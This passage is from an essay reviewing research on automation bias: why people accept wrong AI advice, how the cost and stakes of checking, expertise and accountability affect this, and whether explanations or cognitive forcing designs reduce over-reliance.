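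Before their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried a reading task, in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. They stopped two preregistered studies early because the effects did not look large. They now think that five paragraphs were too easy to skim, and at least 17 of 57 participants in one group did mention skimming or searching. That may well be the reason. But if researchers decide that a task took little effort only after it fails to produce the effect, the view that people skip checks to save effort becomes hard to refute. Researchers could avoid this by measuring beforehand how long people need to do the task and to check an answer.

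### When checking costs as much as doing the work

A route drawn through a maze is an unusually good explanation because it contains everything needed to check whether the answer is right. Few answers from a language model come with everything needed to check them. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract has to read the contract to be sure of the summary, and that reading is the work the summary was supposed to save.

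The number of claims adds to the effort of checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a finding that almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain claims worth checking, and concludes that users cannot realistically verify them all. The rule above describes how a person with limited time might choose which to check.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of 368,644 replies to claims or recommendations that they could have checked. In the rest, they carried on without openly questioning the answer. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Part of that gap may exist because the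 collections do not always preserve the sources that users saw on the screen.

The 28.7% includes users who asked the chatbot whether it was sure and leaves out those who looked the answer up elsewhere without mentioning it, so it doesn't measure how often checks succeeded. Asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer is quick but may be a poor use of time. If 5% of answers are wrong and the user's time is worth $12 an hour, a five-second check that finds only 10% of errors breaks even when an uncaught error costs $3.33. A 20-second check that finds 80% breaks even at $1.67.

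If effort deters people from checking, a feature that makes checking easier should help more than one that gives them more to read. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a result of this kind: explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. This fits the maze results, in which the written route did not help. In the video experiment by Møller and colleagues, however, the source was available on the same task, and many people still answered without watching it.

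### Whether users know the odds

The most serious objection to this view is that people often don't know how likely the system is to be wrong. Someone who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 20% will mistakenly skip checks that are well worth making, though the choice may be reasonable given that belief.

Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot that was wrong about half the time. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes the project as three experiments with more than 1,300 participants. In one experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with access to the chatbot were more confident than people without it (77.0% against 65.3%), and their confidence did not detectably fall as the number of wrong answers rose. They seem not to have noticed how often it was wrong.

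But these participants earned nothing extra for a right answer, so under the rule they had little reason to check, even at a 50% error rate. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These people rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. One would expect this pattern from people who are checking, though they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The payment may have made checking more worthwhile, or the feedback may have shown people how often the chatbot was wrong. The experiment introduced both at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

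The experiments in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, are harder to explain as a sensible saving of effort. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, using questions chosen because the language model nearly always got them wrong. They could always decline to answer. In one of the five experiments (812 participants), some people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Among these, people who could consult the AI got 17% right and declined 2% of the time, compared with 33% and 21% for people without it. Those with AI therefore lost about 6 cents per question on average, and would have done better to decline every one. Yet their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100, against 37.7 without AI.

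People were somewhat more careful when they had money at stake, consulting the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 when they did not. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational, so they picked questions on which the AI would fail to rule out sensible delegation as an explanation for the results. A person who knows chatbots from everyday questions might reasonably have expected better answers, but people who judge the AI's accuracy on hard questions by its record on easy ones will overestimate it when checking matters most.

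The way a model phrases its answers can distort the estimate further. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), which tested models that are now old, found that people relied on about 65% of the answers the models worded with certainty. If confident wording is a poor guide to accuracy, people who use it to decide what to check will skip some of the wrong answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people on the items it got right but made no meaningful difference on the ones it got wrong.

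A further mistake is to confuse how good a system is in general with how likely it is to be right about the case at hand. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, suggest that over-reliance is often base rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something is to begin with. Suppose software flags 90% of damaged shoes and also, wrongly, 10% of undamaged ones, and that 2% of shoes are damaged. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged shoe really is damaged is

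(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155.

A worker who thinks of the software as "90% accurate" may assume that a flag has a 10% chance of being wrong, when the true figure is about 84%. For the 20-second check described earlier, she would think checking worthwhile only if a wrong flag cost more than 83 cents, when the true threshold is about 10 cents. Mikhaylova and colleagues offer this as a theory and have not yet shown that it explains how people behave.

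Underestimating errors cannot fully explain why people skip the check, because the students in Skitka's flight task overestimated the aid's error rate and still deferred to it. Saving effort also does not easily explain *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that Biswas and Lin mention, in which lawyers submitted court decisions invented by an AI system and a federal court sanctioned them. A lawyer can look up a decision in minutes, so skipping that check could have seemed sensible only to someone who thought the chance of an invented decision was close to zero, or who never considered it.

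Those who see skipping the check as a sensible saving of effort can reply that people do use information about reliability when they have it. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to label distorted photographs and showed them an AI's suggested label and confidence level. Participants with no special reason to work alone accepted the suggestion without trying the task on 73% of the photographs where the AI did better than people, but on only 22% of those where people did better. Some of this difference may reflect how clear the photographs were rather than the displayed confidence, but either way participants were choosing when to save effort.

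Outside experiments, workers often don't know the software's error rate, and skipping checks keeps them from learning it. A worker who never opens the data sheets never sees the software make a mistake, so in her experience it makes none. Checking a few shoes at random each week would let her estimate the error rate to use in the rule, even when no single check is worth the time.

### When someone else bears the loss

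Even a user who knows the exact odds may skip a worthwhile check, because the rule's result depends on whose loss is counted. Suppose the shop pays the worker per photograph, so the 20-second check reduces her earnings. A wrong material does $10 of damage in postage, refunds and annoyance, but she bears only 50 cents of that, as an awkward conversation with her supervisor.

| Invented example, per check | Worker | Everyone, including the worker |
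|---|---|---|
| Loss from an uncaught error | $0.50 | $10.00 |
| Expected saving (5% × 80% × loss) | 2 cents | 40 cents |
| Checking cost | 6.7 cents | 6.7 cents |
| Is the check worth making? | No | Yes |

Skipping the check saves her a net 4.7 cents but leaves everyone combined 33 cents worse off. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality. Her reasoning is sound, so teaching her about automation bias would not change the result. She would check if her own share of the loss rose above $1.67 or the check took less than six seconds.

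The gap is likely to be wider where mistakes are more serious. A wrong diagnosis harms the patient much more than the doctor, and a content moderator may never meet the person whose post they removed. Holstein and colleagues single out medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation because large caseloads make effort burdensome there, while pay may not reflect the value of independent judgement. Employers often set both the caseload and the pay. If a hospital's quota leaves two minutes per scan, a radiologist who accepts the software's reading may be making the best use of that time.

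Holstein and colleagues also tested whether a bonus could close this kind of gap. In their photograph experiment, one group earned 6p for every right answer. Another earned 3p for a right answer and a further 3p if they had chosen to work it out themselves. A third earned 3p for a right answer and a further 6p if they had chosen to work it out themselves on a photograph where the AI had low confidence.

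| Payment | Suggestions accepted without trying | Right answers overall | Right answers where people do better than the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The first column includes right suggestions as well as wrong ones, so it does not measure over-reliance. Paying people for effort on every photograph cut that figure by three quarters but made them slightly less accurate. Some had learned to press the button for working alone and then enter the AI's answer. This happened at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% without a bonus. A few of these matches must have been honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they did it for the money. The targeted bonus worked better, though people found it more tiring and finished fewer photographs. It also requires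 a system whose confidence predicts its errors well.

Harm to society can also be larger than the sum of the individual losses. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that many institutions may buy the same system and so share its weaknesses. If 100 hospitals all accept the same software's readings, they will miss the same kind of tumour at the same time, whereas 100 doctors using their own judgement would mostly make different mistakes. No hospital's results will look unusual beside the others'. One doctor who checked and reported the fault could help patients in all 100 hospitals, but she does not count that benefit when deciding whether a check is worth two minutes.

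Ibrahim and colleagues also warn that people who let AI do their thinking may lose the skill to do it themselves. Their checks would then be less likely to find errors. If the shop worker's detection rate fell from 80% to 40%, her break-even loss would double to $3.33, and she would have even less reason to check. Each skipped check might have been a sensible saving of effort at the time, but together they could leave nobody at the shop able to tell when the software is wrong.

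## Whether higher stakes, accountability and expertise remove the bias

Suppose the shop starts to deduct the cost of every wrong label from the worker's pay. If her processing had been shallow because nothing depended on the labels, she should now think about them more. If she had been sensibly saving effort because checks were not worth her time, she should now make more of them. Both explanations therefore predict that higher stakes will reduce over-reliance. Their predictions about accountability and expertise are also similar, but differ in the details.

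| Change | If people process advice shallowly | If people sensibly save effort |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cost the user more | She thinks about the content of each recommendation | She checks where a check now pays and still skips the rest |
| She must justify her decisions | She thinks harder because she expects to give reasons | She checks more if she answers for accuracy, and less if she answers for speed |
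| She is an expert at the task | She can judge the content, so simple cues sway her less | Her checks are quicker and find more errors, but she may also have learned that the system is nearly always right |

Both views also imply that an expert should rarely follow wrong advice if she cares about the result, knows that the system can fail and can check it at a glance. She has the motivation and the ability to think, and checking takes almost no effort. If experts in her position still follow wrong advice regularly, neither explanation is complete.

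### Stakes and accountability

In the laboratory, small payments have reduced over-reliance without removing it. Shaw and Nave paid participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right, but these participants still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. However, 20 cents is not much to lose. Researchers cannot let patients come to harm to see whether doctors then check more, so experiments on high stakes usually have to simulate the danger.

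Romeo and Conti describe one such experiment by Sato and colleagues, in which people worked with a warning system that was right 70% of the time. Participants in the high-risk group trusted the system more than the others did, particularly when they had a lot to do, but they still divided their attention well enough to monitor it. They may have trusted it more because people with a lot to lose are keener to have help. The finding counts against the idea that danger by itself makes people sceptical, although it concerns trust, not the number of errors people accepted.

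In the main experiment on accountability, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000, *Accountability and Automation Bias*) gave people a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of the errors that define automation bias. Both explanations predict this. Distinguishing between them would require holding people accountable for something that checking makes worse. For example, a supervisor who requires the shop worker to get through 500 photographs an hour makes her accountable but gives her a reason to check less.

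Accountability did not have the same effect on professional pilots. In their 1998 cockpit study, Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable the pilots were and found no significant difference in performance. Perhaps pilots already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them, so the instruction added nothing. The researchers then went back through the data and found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they used the automation, double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This finding is tentative because they looked for it only after the main comparison, and conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check their instruments without the feeling causing the checks.

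An experiment by Kupfer and colleagues on recruitment software, also summarised by Romeo and Conti, comes closer to distinguishing the two views. Telling people that the AI could make errors led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Stressing that they were responsible for the decision had no significant effect on checking. These results fit slightly better with the view that people are sensibly saving effort, because the warning gave them a reason to think checking was more worthwhile, while the reminder of responsibility changed neither the likelihood of an error nor its consequences. But a reminder is a weak form of accountability, and participants might have behaved differently if they had expected to defend each choice to a rejected applicant.

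### Crowd workers and professionals

Much of the research on AI advice uses crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on online marketplaces. They earn more per hour by finishing sooner and rarely have a stake in the result. If automation bias occurred mainly in people with these incentives, the experiments would overstate the bias in hospitals and offices.

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) examined 37 studies in which people used AI to interpret information or make decisions, and looked for reasons why the results conflict. By their count, nine studies found evidence of automation bias and four did not. In each of those four, experts were given tasks that matched their own work. Ziadeh and Knoche argue that this match between expertise and task could explain a large part of the conflict.

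Among the studies that found automation bias, five used crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them unfamiliar work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three gave experts realistic tasks, and the evidence of bias was much weaker in those. These counts are approximate because they add up to ten instead of nine, and the list of nine includes one study twice.

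Both explanations predict this pattern, since the crowd workers had little motivation to think and little to gain from checking. But the pattern rests on very few studies. Only seven gave experts tasks suited to their expertise, and three of those still found some bias. The groups also differed in more than motivation. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, for example whether someone would reoffend, and such predictions are harder to check than a statement about the present. Ziadeh and Knoche note that this difficulty can increase automation bias. Few of the studies reported how complex their data were or how clear-cut the cases were, so nobody can adjust the comparison for these differences.

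Experts also differ from non-experts in more than knowledge. A doctor reading a scan knows more than a crowd worker, probably cares more, and may be more inclined to ignore a computer. Unless a study reports its under-reliance rate, a finding of "no automation bias" might reflect careful checking or a general dislike of the software.

One of the four studies that found no bias is harder to dismiss in this way. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined real decisions by staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline. A technical fault had given some calls the wrong risk score, and the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation on those calls. They were doing their own job, with a child's safety at stake, and they had information from the call that the algorithm lacked. This is encouraging evidence that professionals can catch errors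 outside the laboratory, at least when they have independent information.

A proper test of the crowd-worker explanation would give professionals and crowd workers the same cases with the same wrong advice, and vary the payment in both groups. Higher pay for crowd workers should narrow the gap if it comes from motivation, but should make little difference if they lack the knowledge to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

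Doctors also show automation bias in experiments, which low motivation among crowd workers cannot explain. The clinicians in Goddard's pooled analysis made more errors when the computer was wrong. In a 2018 experiment by Bond and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, 30 physicians read electrocardiograms with and without automated diagnoses. Wrong automated diagnoses lowered accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows, and from about 86% to 27% among the other physicians. Specialist training helped, but wrong diagnoses still misled the fellows on a task from their own field.

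### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician staff member. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely and often disagree. The estimate matters because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can wrongly come back negative.

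Each participant first judged 20 images alone. After a two-week break, they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system rather than simulated errors. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided judgements (7%), someone who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer that agreed with the AI's wrong estimate. In another 29, someone who had been wrong without the AI switched to a right answer that agreed with the AI.

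The 7% is within the 6% to 11% range that Rosbach and colleagues quote from the review by Goddard and colleagues, but it is not the share of wrong recommendations that participants accepted. That share was probably well above 7%, because the denominator of the 7% includes every judgement on which the AI was right and the numerator leaves out people who were wrong both times.

Some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. Someone who estimates 24% today could easily estimate 27% for the same image two weeks later, which would count as crossing the threshold. No group judged the images twice without help, so the experiment cannot show how often this happened. It also cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing the images a second time, because everyone did the unaided round first.

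However, the AI's advice reduced participants' average error in estimating the percentage, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. The two results are compatible because estimates can move closer to the truth on most images and still cross the 25% line in the wrong direction on a few. Those crossings matter more than the average error for a patient whose sample is near the line.

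Rosbach and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much each source contributed to the final answer. The participant's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The researchers call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. But the average of two independent, about equally reliable estimates is usually closer to the truth than either alone, and the research on advice-taking that they cite puts the sensible weight at around one half.

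Participants also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though by less. A careful person who could not tell which estimate was better would do the same. Some of the harmful switches could therefore have resulted from a policy that helped on average, which makes the experiment weaker evidence against the effort-saving view than the word "anchoring" suggests.

Time pressure had mixed effects. Both explanations predict that it will increase reliance, since a hurried person is less able to think and has less time to check. Average reliance did rise, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate. Harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 judgements both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. With so few cases and such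 wide variation, that difference may be due to chance.

Jovchevski and colleagues call an error biased only if the person had a reasonable chance to check, and a ten-second limit might also take away that chance. The limit is also a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting and a pathologist can still spend longer on a difficult one. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier experiments that disagree, with time pressure increasing reliance on automation in one and reducing it in another.

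More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Each step up a four-level scale of experience was associated with a fall of 0.06 in reliance, or 0.18 between people with less than five years' experience and people with more than 15. Only two participants were in the lowest group, so that comparison provides little evidence about beginners. Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced pathologists may underuse a system when it is right, so lower reliance does not necessarily mean better judgement.

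Participants who were more confident when they worked alone relied slightly less on the AI, but those who were more confident with the AI's help relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 when the AI's estimate was available. Since accuracy improved too, some of that extra confidence was justified. Confidence would still be a poor guide to when the AI's advice needs checking, because bad advice can be as reassuring as good advice.

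The participants were experts doing familiar work, but the stakes were low. They volunteered through a professional network, saw none of the patient's clinical background and knew that no treatment depended on the answer. Their expertise did not remove the influence of wrong advice, but the experiment does not show how pathologists would behave with a real patient's treatment at stake.

### What experience protects against

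The best-known demonstration that expertise gives only partial protection is the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists and about 37 among the very experienced. Romeo and Conti report that it fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, or about 57 points, among the moderately experienced, so moderate experience made hardly any difference to the size of the fall.

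The higher figures come from images shown with a right suggestion, so part of each fall is the loss of the help that right suggestions gave. The study had no unaided group, so nobody can say how many images the radiologists would have rated correctly without the wrong suggestions.

Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than experienced ones to accept a suggestion that exaggerated the risk of cancer, but all the groups were about equally likely to accept one that understated it. In a 2024 study by Matzen and colleagues, people also found it harder to notice a target that the AI had missed than to reject a false alarm. This pattern makes sense if people save effort, because an expert can dismiss a false alarm by examining one specific thing, but must search the whole image, as if there were no software, to find a missed tumour.

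The kind of expertise seems to matter more than seniority. When Kücking and colleagues asked 210 nurses and physicians to assess wounds with AI support, those with wound-care training and those who had diagnosed more accurately to begin with were less likely to agree with wrong advice. Age made no significant difference, but people who expected more benefit from the AI were more susceptible. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much more often than people who knew very little or a great deal. Romeo and Conti attribute this to people with moderate knowledge overestimating how well they understood the system.

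Experience can make the bias worse. In flight simulations, Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. The pilots may have been sensibly saving effort, since a pilot with 10,000 hours of reliable automation behind her has learned that checking nearly always finds nothing, and on any given flight she is likely to be right. Shallow processing explains the finding less well, because pilots have both the knowledge to read their instruments and an obvious motive to do so. Long experience may also change what people notice, whether or not they have decided to save effort.

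### When people look and still miss it

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, conclude that automation bias affects experts, and that it occurs in teams as well as individuals. They argue that attention plays a central part in the bias, and that it overlaps with automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated process too loosely and miss its failures. Complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove it.

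They also say that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is reasonable if "prevent" means removing the bias altogether, but too strong if it includes reducing it. Skitka's students followed fewer false recommendations after learning about the two kinds of error, but they still followed more than two in five.

Some results of Skitka's first experiment fit the attention account well. If the students with the aid had been saving effort, they should have felt less strained, or steered better because they spent less time on the gauges. But they rated the task as equally difficult, reported the same effort as the students without the aid, and did not steer detectably better. All the students with the aid remembered that the gauges were always accurate, yet they missed far more of the events that the aid failed to announce than the students without it did.

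Self-reports of effort are imprecise, and the aid may have saved too little work for a questionnaire to detect. Still, the students don't seem to have clearly traded accuracy for ease. They may have stopped noticing the gauges because the aid usually prompted them when to look.

In their accountability experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to a combination of failing to take contrary information into account and believing that the aid's judgement was better than one's own. A person who holds that belief might check carefully and still follow the aid.

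Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, examined what operators did before they followed an automated aid's wrong diagnosis of a fault. The operators supervised a simulated technical system and could call up its readings to check the diagnosis. Some made only an incomplete check. Some found the contradictory readings and discounted them. Others called up the contradictory readings but apparently did not take in what they showed.

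A study that treats looking as checking can wrongly count this last group as having checked. A log would show that these operators consulted the evidence, and an eye-tracker might show that they looked straight at it. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, they seem to have the strong form of the bias, because they followed the aid with the contradicting evidence in front of them. But if they never registered the contradiction, they did not knowingly prefer the aid to the evidence.

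A likely reason is that the aid tells people what to expect. An operator who has just read "leaking valve" may take a slightly odd pressure reading as confirmation, though it would have puzzled her if she had started without a diagnosis. On this account, she makes the mistake despite taking the time and trying to get the answer right. Raising the stakes could make her check the reading again, but she would still misinterpret it.

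Defenders of shallow processing might say that the term already covers looking at a reading without taking it in. But the two accounts differ on how much incentives should help. If the operator was not thinking hard enough, a strong incentive should help her see the contradiction. If the diagnosis has changed how she interprets the reading, an incentive may help only if it also leads her to consider other diagnoses. Researchers could test this by paying operators well for right answers, recording which readings they opened and then asking what those readings had shown.

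Seeing an aid fail may reduce the bias more than being told to try harder. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that a failure of the aid changed how people used it more than a run of correct diagnoses did. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, summarised by Romeo and Conti, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than people who saw its strengths first, but they also underestimated what the system could do. Showing people errors early might replace some over-reliance with under-reliance, unless they also learn where errors are likely to occur.

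### The AI Act's demand for awareness

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of the bias, interpret the output correctly and decide not to follow it. Awareness can help, as the warning in Kupfer's recruitment experiment did. But the pilots who shut down an engine because of one false message already knew that such a message was not enough reason to do so. Romeo and Conti cite a legal analysis by Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024), which concludes that the Act does not adequately address automation bias in decisions that people and AI systems make together.

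The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. The later one is for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, which would normally include software that helps radiologists read mammograms.

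## Interfaces that show reasons or make users think first

Many researchers hoped that explanations would let users catch a system's errors, so that they would accept more correct recommendations and fewer wrong ones. A worker who sees only the label "sandal" has to examine the photograph to check it. If the software also highlighted the part of the photograph that led to the label, and the highlight fell on the floor beside a boot, she could see at once that something had gone wrong.

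In early studies, people who saw an AI's explanations often did better than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone would have done better still in these studies. In one of them, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with help from an AI that was right 87.0% of the time. When a system is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them spot its errors.

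### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as its users. Crowd workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, while people working alone in pilot studies scored 85% to 87% and 67%. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right, and they earned more for accuracy. Those judging reviews got an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach just by copying the AI.

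Each condition had about 100 people. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw reasons for the recommended answer, either highlighted words in a review or a short written argument for an LSAT answer. Others saw reasons for the two most likely answers.

People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence level did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, they scored 89%, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Adding reasons for the recommended answer made no detectable difference to overall accuracy (88% on the beer reviews). On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, the reasons made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. This raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out.

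For the book reviews, however, showing reasons improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had no trouble with the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

Reasons selected by a person did not make reviewers detectably more accurate than reasons generated by the AI, so poor explanations do not seem to be the cause. For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, so someone who received a wrong recommendation read a competent argument for it, much as a chatbot user might. Highlighting can also mislead. One book review opened with praise and ended negatively, and a reader who saw only the praise highlighted could easily have stopped reading there.

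Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent unchecked acceptance by showing reasons for both answers whenever the AI was less confident. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not detectably improve. Doubting a recommendation could help only if they then found the right answer themselves.

Participants nevertheless liked the human-written version of this design. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for the book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the LSAT questions. A company that chose its interface by survey would have adopted the explanations, even though they did not measurably improve accuracy.

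Both accounts of automation bias can explain these results. People who rely on cues may take the presence of a reason as a sign that the system is competent. People who are trying to save effort need reasons that make errors easy to find, like the drawn routes that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested in large mazes. With a highlighted phrase, however, the reader still has to judge the rest of the review.

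### Making people think before they accept

If people don't use the reasons in front of them, designers can try to make them think before they accept the answer. Techniques for doing this are called cognitive forcing functions, and doctors and pilots already use them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis as examples.

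Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. Participants chose the two ingredients from separate lists of about ten, and a simulated AI recommended a choice from each. On a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and recommended removing something else.

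In the two ordinary designs, the recommendation appeared immediately, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each swap would save and how similar the flavours were. One of these designs also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The forcing designs offered the same recommendation and explanation but changed how people reached them:

- **Deciding first:** people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.
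- **Waiting:** people looked at the meal for 30 seconds, under a message that the AI was processing the image, before its answer appeared.
- **Asking:** people saw the AI's answer only if they clicked a button.

The analysis covered 199 people, most of whom used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of each 12. The table groups the two ordinary designs together and the three forcing designs together.

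| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Best complete answer, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best complete answer, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI's wrong complete answer accepted | n/a | 30% | 26% |

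Forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% when people chose which ingredient to remove. For the complete answer, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which may be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design still chose the right ingredient much less often than people with no AI. Across all questions, people with a forcing design were no more accurate than people with the ordinary designs.

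Buçinca and colleagues do not report under-reliance, but their averages allow a rough estimate. They imply that on the nine questions where the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. Under-reliance rose from roughly 28% to 33%, which cancelled most of the forcing designs' benefit because right recommendations were three times as common as wrong ones. But the gap between the acceptance of right and wrong recommendations also widened, from about 8 points to about 19. If these estimates are close, people became better at telling the AI's good advice from its bad, as well as more suspicious of its advice in general.

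Buçinca's participants rated systems with forcing slightly lower than systems without it on frequent use and trust, but neither difference was statistically significant. On a five-point scale, their wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, and their trust in it averaged 3.72 and 3.91. They found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but preferred them to having no AI. This is a milder reaction than Communications of the ACM describes. It reports that the participants disliked being slowed down, which is a common objection to such designs.

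### People who enjoy thinking

A more troubling objection is that forcing may help least the people who are least inclined to think. Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median score for need for cognition. Forcing lowered over-reliance on the choice of ingredient from 77% to 57% among those above the median. Among those below it, the drop from 50% to 37% was not statistically significant.

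When the AI was wrong, both halves of the sample clearly improved at choosing the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The results differed more for the complete answer, where people who enjoy thinking improved from 2% to 11% and the others had no significant gain. But a significant gain in only one half does not establish that the halves differ, so the evidence that they benefited unequally is weaker than it looks.

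Surprisingly, people who enjoy thinking (those with a high need for cognition) followed the wrong advice more often with the ordinary designs, the opposite of what shallow processing would predict. The same rough calculation suggests that they also accepted about 85% of the right recommendations, compared with only about 57% for the others. Both groups were therefore poor at distinguishing good advice from bad. People with a low need for cognition may simply have paid less attention to the AI, so their lower over-reliance rate could reflect indifference.

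Other research suggests that need for cognition matters. *Communications of the ACM* describes an experiment with 1,000 students at Beijing Normal University in which a general willingness to think influenced scepticism towards ChatGPT's answers more than the wish to know whether a particular claim was accurate. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, most markedly among people low in need for cognition.

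Forcing users to think first may even make automation bias worse. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites as evidence an experiment on false statements by language models, in which people first had to read, highlight or formulate something themselves. This may be because people who have completed a required step feel that they have already checked.

### Why a forcing function might work

A forcing function could reduce over-reliance by interrupting a mental shortcut, as Buçinca and colleagues intended. A 30-second wait prevents people from accepting the answer immediately, and they may use the time to form their own idea.

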